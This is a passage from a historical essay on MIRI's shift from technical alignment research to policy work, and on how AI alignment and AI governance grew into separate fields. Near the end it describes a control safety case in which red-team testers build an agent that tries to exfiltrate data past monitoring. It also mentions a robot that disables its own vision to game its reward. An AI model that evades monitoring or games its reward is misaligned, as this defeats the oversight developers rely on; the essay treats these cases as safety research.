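By then MIRI was spending about six hours on research for every hour of outreach. The total amount of outreach was probably growing, but most of it was talking to AI researchers and preparing to work with them. MIRI thought people at OpenAI, Google, Berkeley and Oxford were often better placed to persuade sceptics.

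MIRI also kept some connection with strategy research. In its October 2016 newsletter, MIRI (2016) listed new articles from AI Impacts among its research updates, including one on what would happen if people used all the world's computer hardware to run AI minds. The listing does not show how much MIRI was still contributing to AI Impacts. In 2015, Soares said that MIRI had sent several potential donors to FHI the year before because FHI needed the money more.

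MIRI was therefore not strictly "technical-only" in these years. It advised a government, publicised forecasting research and helped FHI raise money. But these were occasional side activities, and none grew into a programme on what governments should do.

### The strategic argument of 2017

MIRI explained how its research was supposed to help the world in a fundraising appeal in December 2017. It started from a good outcome, asked what would most likely bring that outcome about, and repeated the question until it reached something people could do immediately. MIRI (2017) set out the argument in eight steps, each of which depends on the next:

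1. Humanity eventually chooses a good long-term future. Nobody can yet say much about what this would be, and anyone who rushed to impose one would probably make catastrophic mistakes.
2. To choose well, people need a stable period in which to gain knowledge and better judgement.
3. Before that, they have to end the "acute risk period", during which somebody could cause an existential catastrophe with AGI. Otherwise they would be making irreversible decisions under severe time pressure.
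4. To end this period, they need some technology that reduces the risk.
5. The likeliest way to get the technology soon enough is to have AGI systems carry out a fairly small set of scientific and engineering tasks.
6. For this, developers need a "minimal aligned AGI", with only the abilities those tasks require.
7. A well-run project has to be ahead of its competitors, and its developers have to understand in detail how their system solves problems.
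8. Leading researchers therefore have to choose types of AI that are relatively easy to understand and align.

MIRI worked on the eighth step. It studied gaps in the theory of reasoning and decision-making and planned to share what it learned with developers. It did not expect that people could align most kinds of AGI, once built, without delays of several years, so it wanted to influence the choice of design early.

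The sixth step limits the AI's abilities because MIRI thought alignment would be very difficult and that every additional ability would make it considerably harder. An AI that helps engineers with a few specific problems does not need to know what the ideal future looks like. Developers could leave the harder task of aligning a fully independent AI until the stable period, when nobody would be racing them. Rob Bensinger of MIRI later warned against reading "minimal" as permission to do the minimum on safety. He said developers should work as hard as possible on alignment and also limit what the system can do.

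MIRI did not name the technology in the fourth step, but it would have to stop other people from causing a catastrophe with their own AGI, or the acute risk period would continue. In this respect the plan resembled Yudkowsky's 2008 proposal, in which the first group to build a sufficiently powerful AI protects everybody else. The important change is that the group in the 2017 plan would use a limited AI and leave the long-term decisions to others. This partly answers the complaint that the earlier plan let a few programmers choose humanity's goals.

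### The political assumptions in the plan

None of the eight steps specifies a role for governments. MIRI said that anyone from a small Silicon Valley company to a large multinational collaboration might build the first AGI, so a government could own the leading project or take part in it. In a footnote, MIRI added that other paths to a good outcome were less likely but still deserved some of the world's resources. A treaty to slow AI down would presumably be one of those paths.

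The plan still relies a good deal on politics. In the seventh step, the leading project must be far enough ahead to spend substantial time on safety. Whether it has that time depends on how fast its rivals move, how much they fear losing and whether their governments support them. MIRI treated this lead as a requirement but did not explain how the project would get it. Dafoe's team at Oxford was studying this sort of question.

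MIRI also wanted the project to have trustworthy leaders, a commitment to the common good, tight security and the ability to keep its research secret. MIRI did not believe any existing project met all its conditions. These conditions are hard to combine because secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a project's leaders are trustworthy. If the project could not prove its good intentions, a foreign government might reasonably regard it as a military threat.

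A project that ended the acute risk period would exercise power over every country, even if its motives were excellent. Other states might try to stop it first. If it succeeded, somebody would have to keep the peace during the stable period, decide who helped choose the future, and prevent the project's leaders from staying in charge. MIRI wrote only that "relevant actors" would use the period to gather knowledge and abilities. The institutions these actors would need fall under what Dafoe called ideal governance.

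Working backwards can also make a plan look better than it is. Step 7 contains two requirements, so there are eight after the goal itself. If, for illustration, each had an 80% chance of being met, independently of the others, the chance of meeting all eight would be about 17%. MIRI claimed only that its route was more likely than any other. In 2016 Soares had guessed that humanity's overall chance of success was fairly low.

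MIRI could reasonably reply that it was describing where its own skills were useful and that other people should work on the politics. It budgeted on the same reasoning. It expected to spend about $1.9 million in 2017 and hoped to reach $3.5 million by 2019, mostly by hiring around ten research staff. It expected to start new initiatives to approach AI risk "from other angles" only if its income grew far beyond what it could use to hire faster.

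### Reasons given at the time and reasons given later

Between 2015 and 2017, MIRI's staff gave several reasons for concentrating on technical research. Soares thought that technical research was slightly more promising than global coordination, and that people had a better record at it. MIRI considered a law on how to build AGI infeasible and thought other groups were better at outreach. It also wanted to do research that universities and companies would not otherwise do.

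MIRI gave a stronger version of the first reason in January 2024. The *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* said that an international agreement would so obviously be difficult to make and enforce that, until recently, MIRI had "much more hope" in a technical solution. In 2015 Soares had said only "slightly more". His colleagues may have been more pessimistic about governments than he was, or everyone at MIRI may have become more pessimistic later. Either way, the 2024 account makes the choice sound easier than Soares did in 2015.

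A reader who had been urging MIRI to change course since 2011 offered another explanation in the discussion of the update. He thought MIRI had been overconfident that it could quickly solve both AI and alignment by itself. This may be true of the early years, when MIRI still hoped to assemble a team to build a Friendly AI. It fits less well with 2016, when Soares would say only that MIRI had a greater than 1% chance of making the first AGI designs easy to align.

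A third possible reason is that politicians would not understand the problem, as Yudkowsky had argued in 2013. MIRI did not give this as a main reason in these years, but it probably still expected officials and the public to react badly. In 2024 it said that both had been more receptive than it expected, and that many non-specialists had responded surprisingly sensibly when they first heard about the risk.

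### How MIRI changed its mind

MIRI lost confidence in its main technical research about three years before it turned to policy. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research programme begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Over the next two years MIRI looked for a better plan, debated with other researchers and wrote up its views. Late in 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he could not see a way out "through hard work alone". Since MIRI did not turn to policy then, disappointment with the research was probably not enough by itself to cause the change.

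The public reaction to AI changed in 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late 2022, and its next model, GPT-4, impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they had expected. Yudkowsky called in *TIME* magazine for an indefinite worldwide ban on new large training runs, the computations that produce the most capable AI systems. The article was the magazine's most-read page for a week. Leading AI scientists and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Later that year Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, attended a US Senate forum where the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, began by asking the participants how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was.

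Bourgon announced the new strategy in January 2024. MIRI would try to bring about an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people until humanity understood such systems far better and could keep them away from malicious or careless people. If governments were not ready to agree to this, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later. Communication would support the policy work, and research would probably be a lower priority than either.

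MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gives the reasons. MIRI had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about agreements between governments, though still not very hopeful. Bourgon wrote that policy work seemed very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to.

### Did MIRI reject its old reasoning?

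MIRI presented the change mainly as a response to new circumstances. In 2015 Soares had compared two unpromising routes and chosen the one that looked slightly better, and in 2024 Bourgon compared them again with different estimates and chose the other. MIRI also kept several parts of its 2017 argument. It still wanted to end the acute risk period, and the proposed halt would give people much the same breathing space as the old plan's stable period. Soares and Yudkowsky now thought that humanity should first try to make people smarter, for example by copying minds into computers, and only then attempt alignment. Soares had mentioned such copying in 2015 as something global coordination might allow.

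The most direct evidence comes from someone who replied on MIRI's behalf in the discussion of the update. They wrote that if AI were easy to use for specific tasks such as building nanotechnology, the priority would instead be to use AI to stop anyone else from destroying the world with it. They would not reduce that plan's chance of success to make the United States and the European Union more likely to agree on monitoring large computing clusters. They would also be much less enthusiastic about government intervention without the premise that nobody will solve alignment in time. At least one person at MIRI therefore still accepted the 2017 reasoning and rejected only its estimate of how hard alignment is.

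But MIRI had also misjudged the public and politicians, who responded better than it had expected. Nobody can know whether they would have listened in 2017, because MIRI hardly tried. The White House's conclusions in 2016 suggest that senior officials would have been polite and done little. ChatGPT later gave millions of people direct experience of a capable AI, which no briefing could have done. On this evidence, MIRI was probably right that an early campaign for a worldwide halt would have failed. It is less clear that modest policy work, such as studying how governments could monitor AI projects, would also have failed, and such work would have been useful when the opportunity came.

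Rising computing costs had already weakened Yudkowsky's old objection to regulating computers. They also made the ban he proposed in 2023 easier to enforce, because it covered only large training runs. MIRI did not list rising costs among the developments that changed its mind.

Some people thought MIRI was making a new mistake. Lisa Thiergart, who worked there, recorded her disagreement in the update. She accepted a short-term push on policy but thought research was MIRI's greater advantage in the longer run. She wanted more technical work that regulators could use, such as research on safety standards and how to measure compliance with them. She expected to achieve more over the following one to three years by persuading scientists and AI company leaders than by hoping for substantial regulation.

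Others objected to MIRI's pessimism about alignment. One reader estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed an original approach to the problem, and many of those shared the same assumptions. He compared them to the physicists who spent decades searching for the ether before Einstein showed that they did not need it. Another feared that MIRI would discourage young researchers without influencing politicians. The first objection is stronger, since the failure of a few similar attempts is weak evidence about approaches nobody has tried. However, it gives no reason to expect a breakthrough before companies build the systems MIRI fears. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median forecast put AGI nine years away.

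### MIRI's policy work since 2024

MIRI now has a communications team and a Technical Governance Team, and it does much less alignment research than before. Its objective, according to *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024), is to convince the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide before it is too late. Such a halt would need ways to detect large training runs and check that countries were keeping their promises, so MIRI still has a use for technical people. MIRI also does some work in Washington, though its staff say that the legal limit on lobbying by charities restricts this. The limit also covers paid staff time, so MIRI cooperates with organisations that have more freedom to campaign.

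In its end-of-2024 review, MIRI (2024) reported that it was carrying out the new strategy and had enough money for about two years. It was raising funds again in 2025. In the online discussion of that appeal, MIRI (2025) told donors to expect a variety of experiments, many of which would fail, and said it preferred to try things that nobody else was trying. Soares had described MIRI's research strategy in nearly the same way in 2016.

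## How far the split explains two separate fields, 2016 to 2026

By the time MIRI turned to policy in 2024, other people had built AI governance into a field. Like technical alignment, it had its own grants, careers advice and research institutes. MIRI had left policy to others before most of these existed, but that does not prove that its choice kept the two fields apart. If it did, the division should have spread from the three early organisations to later ones through money, advice or people, and organisations that did both kinds of work should have found it fairly easy to keep them together.

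### How separate the fields became

Open Philanthropy began making grants related to AI in about 2015, without distinguishing clearly between alignment and governance. The following year, Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* described two kinds of useful work: solving technical problems that might otherwise lead to accidents, and analysing "strategic and policy considerations". He was more tentative about the second. By then Daniel Dewey, formerly one of FHI's first technical safety researchers, led Open Philanthropy's work on AI. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017) distinguished misalignment risks from strategic risks and wanted to build a field for each. Luke Muehlhauser, who had run MIRI when it narrowed its work to technical research, later took charge of the governance grants.

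Careers advice divided at about the same time. In June 2017 the non-profit 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers, was promoting its new *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, by Brundage. The guide covered the questions that needed answers, the jobs to aim for and how to get them. The organisation later added a guide to AI policy work in the United States and a review of careers in AI governance and coordination.

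Training programmes also specialise. Rough estimates from spring 2026 were that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete technical research fellowships in AI safety that year. Another 15 to 20 programmes prepared people for governance and policy, and perhaps 500 people a year completed them.

The fields tend to publish in different places, though the line is less clear here. Machine-learning researchers present their results mainly at conferences, so Dewey wanted to support alignment workshops at them. GovAI says its researchers have published in the politics journal *International Organization*, but also at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

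The evidence from companies is mixed. OpenAI and DeepMind both had safety teams by 2017, when Dewey praised them for publishing research together. OpenAI also built up a policy team, which Brundage joined in 2018. But the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Allan Dafoe* lists Dafoe, the founder of GovAI, as Director of Frontier Safety and Governance at Google DeepMind. His title suggests that at least one company put some of both kinds of work under the same manager.

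### How many people work in each field

The most recent worldwide count, from 2025, found about 600 people working full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work, including governance, policy and advocacy. Its compiler listed 67 active technical organisations and 49 others, then guessed how many people worked at each after looking at staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. A similar count in 2022 found far fewer people.

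| | Technical | Non-technical |
|---|---|---|
| Count made in 2022 | 300 | 100 |
| Count made in 2025 | 600 | 500 |
| Yearly growth, comparing the two counts | 26% | 71% |
| Yearly growth, using only the 2025 data | 21% | about 30% |

The last row suggests that much of the non-technical side's apparent fivefold growth in three years came from finding people whom the earlier count had missed. In the discussion of *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), the compiler and a reader debated adjustments of a few people at a time. For example, the Leverhulme Centre had 21 senior and junior research fellows, but the compiler counted only five because many of them also worked elsewhere. He allowed ten for people outside the organisations on his list, because he had found about eight of them among 45 researchers who listed AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar.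 By 2025, more than 300 researchers listed that interest.

The growth rates in the last row mostly measure how often people founded new organisations, because the 2025 count assumes that every organisation has had its present number of staff since it opened. The count also leaves out people who work on safety only part of the time, and a reader thought it gave Google DeepMind too few staff. The figures show that each field employs several hundred people and that technical work is probably still the larger of the two, but they are too rough to show which is growing faster.

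### What Open Philanthropy paid for

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, funded both MIRI and FHI, so it could have spread their division of labour to later organisations. In 2016 it assessed MIRI almost entirely on its technical research, for which MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months. The reviewers included eight academics and four technical advisers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research programme.

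Open Philanthropy concluded that the results, taken together, were about what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. Its advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind most recent progress in AI, led to transformative AI within 20 years. "Transformative" here means at least as important as the Industrial Revolution. Open Philanthropy therefore decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers.

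MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they did not have enough time to discuss the work with its staff. The review is therefore weak evidence about the mathematics, but it does show how specialising affected MIRI's funding, since MIRI had almost no other research to offer a funder who doubted its mathematics. Open Philanthropy's *AI Impacts* (2017) records that, around the same time, the grantmaker gave $32,000 for work on strategic questions to AI Impacts, the forecasting project that MIRI had supported. If MIRI had had a large strategy team, it might have won more money for that kind of work.

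Open Philanthropy did not need MIRI's example to separate technical from strategic work. Karnofsky started from two dangers, that people might misuse a powerful AI to seize control and that an AI might cause a disaster its makers never intended. He thought leading machine-learning researchers should work on preventing accidents, while institutions with strong policy expertise considered how governments and companies should respond to different scenarios. He cited Bostrom's work at FHI as an example of strategic research, but the distinction did not depend on FHI either.

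The grantmaker also found that funding had different effects in the two fields. Dewey said that universities already had people with the skills for alignment research. A new research area needs professors who can supervise students, students who want to work on the problems, and workshops where they can meet. Each is hard to get without the others, but a funder could pay for all of them at once. Open Philanthropy had made large grants to Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley and Yoshua Bengio's institute in Montreal, and was planning fellowships for doctoral students.

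For strategy, Dewey could not find an academic field whose members already understood geopolitics, technology policy and machine learning. He said that Open Philanthropy was "not really sure how to build this field". It funded FHI, talked to governments, think tanks and companies, and made a few experimental grants to see who would do useful work.

Even when Open Philanthropy found suitable people, it was often unsure what they should try to achieve. Muehlhauser illustrated this difficulty in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*. If a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise achieves nothing, its expected benefit is 40 units. If it also has a 30% chance of causing 100 units of harm, its expected benefit falls to 10. Stricter regulation in America and Europe could cause such harm if it moved AI development to countries with lower safety standards.

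Muehlhauser did have a model of success in a group that two American foundations funded in 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up with more than 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. The group's report alarmed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who created a programme that had helped to eliminate more than 7,600 warheads by 2013. Those researchers knew what they wanted Congress to do, whereas people in AI governance still disagreed in the early 2020s about whether slower progress would make AI safer.

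Open Philanthropy probably widened the gap between the two fields by building technical research mainly through computer science departments and governance research through think tanks and new institutes. There is little sign that it was copying a division between MIRI and Oxford, since Oxford's FHI did both kinds of work and received far more money from Open Philanthropy than MIRI did.

### Careers advice and staff

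The link between Oxford and 80,000 Hours is easier to trace, because Brundage was at FHI when he wrote the careers guide. Many newcomers therefore learned what a career in AI policy was from an Oxford researcher. Open Philanthropy later gave GovAI just over $2.5 million to build the field of AI governance research and train people to enter it. Newcomers learned about governance from people who had worked at FHI, and MIRI had no comparable programme.

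GovAI says its former staff have gone on to DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, to government, and to think tanks such as CSET and RAND. Jade Leung led OpenAI's governance team after leaving GovAI, then became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models.

These moves show that FHI and GovAI supplied people for governance jobs, but not that the jobs would have stayed empty without them. A company whose products worry governments needs policy staff in any case, and could find them at law firms or in the civil service. Nobody seems to have made the comparison needed to settle this, which is whether companies that hired from Oxford organised safety and policy differently from similar companies that did not.

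The grantmakers' careers do not fit the idea that staff carried each organisation's speciality with them. Dewey came from Oxford but made the early grants to machine-learning researchers, while Muehlhauser, who had led MIRI into mathematics, went on to fund governance.

### Would the fields have separated anyway?

One reason to think so is that the two kinds of work need different knowledge. Alignment researchers have to understand how AI systems learn. Many people in governance need to know how an agency writes a rule or how a treaty works, and some governance jobs require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree.

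Dafoe thought that the difference between professions also affected when each field started. In his interview with Wiblin and Harris, he recalled people at the 2017 Asilomar conference on AI saying that strategy was about where AI safety had been two years earlier, at a conference in Puerto Rico. At the time of the Puerto Rico conference, interest in AI safety was almost a secret. According to one story, a doctoral student and supervisor ran into each other there, neither having known that the other cared about the subject. Dafoe suggested that AI researchers noticed the danger first because they were closest to the technology, and that social scientists and politicians followed.

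If differences in training were the main cause, the work should have divided even inside an institute that did both technical and governance research. FHI is a close but imperfect test of this. Nobody forced it to specialise, yet it set up a separate governance team in 2017. However, MIRI had already handed it strategic research, and FHI's researchers attributed the team to their doubts about purely technical solutions, not to differences in training.

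Technical alignment research also developed largely outside MIRI. In June 2016 Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt, Christiano and two colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described the risk of accidents in terms of ordinary machine learning. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might disable its own vision. The four named here were also the advisers who reviewed MIRI's mathematics for Open Philanthropy that year.

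Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind followed in 2017 with a method for teaching an AI from human feedback. The AI tries some behaviours, people judge them, and the AI learns to do more of what they prefer. Dewey thought this was very promising and connected much of the research with Christiano's ideas. He also reported that it had been easier than expected to find problems that interested both machine-learning researchers and Open Philanthropy.

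Most of the people who built this field neither came from MIRI nor took up its mathematics, which suggests that MIRI's decision to specialise did not shape the field. Christiano had worked with MIRI, however, and Open Philanthropy credited it with describing the problem of giving AI the right values long before most others. Steinhardt and Amodei had criticised MIRI's technical approach in 2013, and a larger policy team would not have answered their objections, so they would probably have gone into machine learning whatever MIRI did about policy.

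Demand from governments explains the governance field's size better than its existence. 80,000 Hours' *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination* links the growing interest in regulation to late 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing chatbot brought AI to public attention. Non-technical organisations also grew faster from about 2023, according to the 2025 head count. But by then Open Philanthropy had been funding governance for years, and GovAI had already left Oxford. Government demand therefore cannot have caused the original separation, although it gave people in governance many more places to work.

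The early split mostly explains who started the governance field and how it began. Someone who was active in 2015 guessed that no more than 30 people were then doing research on existential risk from AI, and MIRI had three researchers, so a decision by one small organisation could matter. If MIRI had kept working on strategy, the subject might have developed sooner and stayed closer to technical research, and FHI might have had a rival in defining it. But one more strategy team in Berkeley probably could not have kept lawyers, diplomats and machine-learning engineers in a single field once each group numbered in the hundreds.

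### What separation may have cost

In *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, wrote that people who feared advanced AI had worked hard on making dangerous systems safe but had done very little to discourage anyone from building them. When she raised the idea, people tended to dismiss it as impossible or as something only extremists would attempt.

Grace replied that societies often hold back technologies that somebody would find useful, such as human cloning and nuclear power. She also argued that slowing AI did not have to mean a worldwide ban. For example, researchers could decline to work on the riskiest projects or persuade colleagues of the risks. She doubted that the usual arms race picture applied, since a country that expects the winning AI to kill everyone gains nothing by building it first.

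The division of labour may have contributed to this neglect. Alignment researchers could assume that slowing AI was a job for governance researchers, who were few and had been told to wait until they understood the problem better. But both fields also believed that AI could not be slowed. Dafoe said in a 2017 talk that stopping AI progress was politically infeasible, and MIRI had long thought much the same. Even if everybody worried about AI had worked in one institute, they might still have ignored the question.

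Another complaint concerns the balance between research and advocacy within AI governance. In 2025 an American campaigner for AI regulation counted 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates on AI governance in the United States, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He read the public websites of organisations he knew from three years in the field and classified people by job title. He split the time of managers and support staff between the two groups, and left out government employees and most professors. He did not publish the list.

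He argued that research does nothing until somebody uses it to change a decision. A surveyor is valuable to a building site with a thousand workers because better plans help all of them, but if there are only two workers, both should be building walls. He thought most governance research was even less directly useful, because it rarely discussed a particular law and had to pass through several other specialists before it reached a politician.

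He tried allowing for the researchers who also talk to politicians. If 200 researchers each spent a tenth of their time on advocacy and were half as effective at it as full-time advocates, the balance would be about 180 researchers to 65 advocates, still nearly three to one.

The comparison with builders leaves out the main reason for doing the research, which is that people in AI governance, unlike builders, often do not know whether what they propose would help. Sending more advocates to Congress with a harmful proposal would make matters worse. The campaigner also had a personal stake in the argument, since most of the large funders of AI safety had refused to support his organisation. But his criticism is stronger when governments are about to decide, because a paper published after the vote cannot improve the law.

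The imbalance may come partly from the field's beginnings at Oxford. Universities reward publications, and the people who defined AI governance at FHI were researchers who advised newcomers to be cautious about lobbying. The imbalance therefore has more to do with how governance began than with its separation from alignment.

### What each field gained

Separation probably helped alignment gain the respect of computer scientists. Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's way of communicating had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, and that some avoided working on it for fear of being associated with MIRI. A doctoral student could study why an image classifier misidentifies a slightly altered picture of a panda without having to defend predictions about the end of the world or a plan for world government.

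Karnofsky had a similar worry about policy. He thought publicity had already led to crude and inaccurate reporting about AI risk, which might provoke early or harmful regulation. Keeping technical research apart from campaigns for regulation made it easier for scientists to take part in the research without seeming to endorse the campaigns.

The governance field attracted people whom a single organisation in Berkeley would have struggled to recruit. By 2022, most of Open Philanthropy's governance grants supported people who, as far as it knew, did not share its concern with the very distant future. Specialists in export controls or Chinese industry could do useful work without accepting the arguments in *Superintelligence*. Their research might also persuade officials who would have ignored Bostrom.

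Sociological research suggests that the fields still remained close in other ways. In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied online forums, careers advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research and prize competitions. They concluded that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future had formed one AI safety community, whose methods of recruiting members and producing knowledge reinforced each other. Members then took jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations.

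If they are right, the fields gained different skills but not always independent judgement. A policy researcher who repeats an alignment researcher's forecast provides little check on it when both learned their assumptions from the same forum. Many grants went to people outside this community, so the description does not fit everyone in governance, but it fits the field's founders rather well.

### Work that needs both kinds of knowledge

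Some problems are hard to assign to either side, such as how rivals could check each other's compliance with an agreement, which Dafoe asked about in his agenda. A diplomat can negotiate a limit on the size of AI systems but can't design the check, and an engineer who doesn't know what the treaty permits may design the wrong check.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Anka Reuel, Ben Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) collects problems of this sort. According to the paper, technical work can show where rules are needed, help people judge whether a proposed rule would work, and provide ways to enforce it. The paper groups its questions by what someone might want to govern, such as data, computing power or finished models, and by what they would need to do, such as assess it, gain access to it or verify a claim about it.

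Governance funders supported such work before it had this name. In 2020 Muehlhauser listed research on how to gain high confidence in advanced AI systems among the few aims he thought clearly worth pursuing. Such research could count as alignment if it was meant to improve a system, or as governance if it helped a regulator decide whether to allow one.

A recent example is the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers already write them for nuclear plants and railways. In *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (2025), Tomek Korbak and colleagues from the British institute and Redwood Research, an American safety group, showed how one might work for an AI agent inside a company. The developer has to argue that the agent would fail to smuggle out confidential data even if it tried.

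The developer first builds a test version of the company's computer system, with the same monitoring. A team of testers then creates an agent that tries to steal the data, and the developer measures how often it succeeds. A good test result is strong evidence about the real system only if the testers made their agent about as capable of theft as the real one, the monitoring works at least as well in the company as in the test, and the developer has estimated the remaining risk cautiously.

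Judging the claims takes technical skill, but deciding how much risk is acceptable is a political question that experiments can't settle. A developer might tolerate a 1% chance of losing its data, while a government that fears the theft of a dangerous model might not.

Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has also required developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by deliberately trying to make them fail. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Legislators needed a quantity that officials could measure and that had some connection with danger. Computing power is easy to count but becomes a worse guide when developers find ways to get the same abilities from less of it, so officials will need technical advice to keep the threshold useful.

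Unpublished hiring data available by spring 2026 pointed to high demand among employers for candidates who understood both AI and policy, but most training programmes still prepared students for one or the other.
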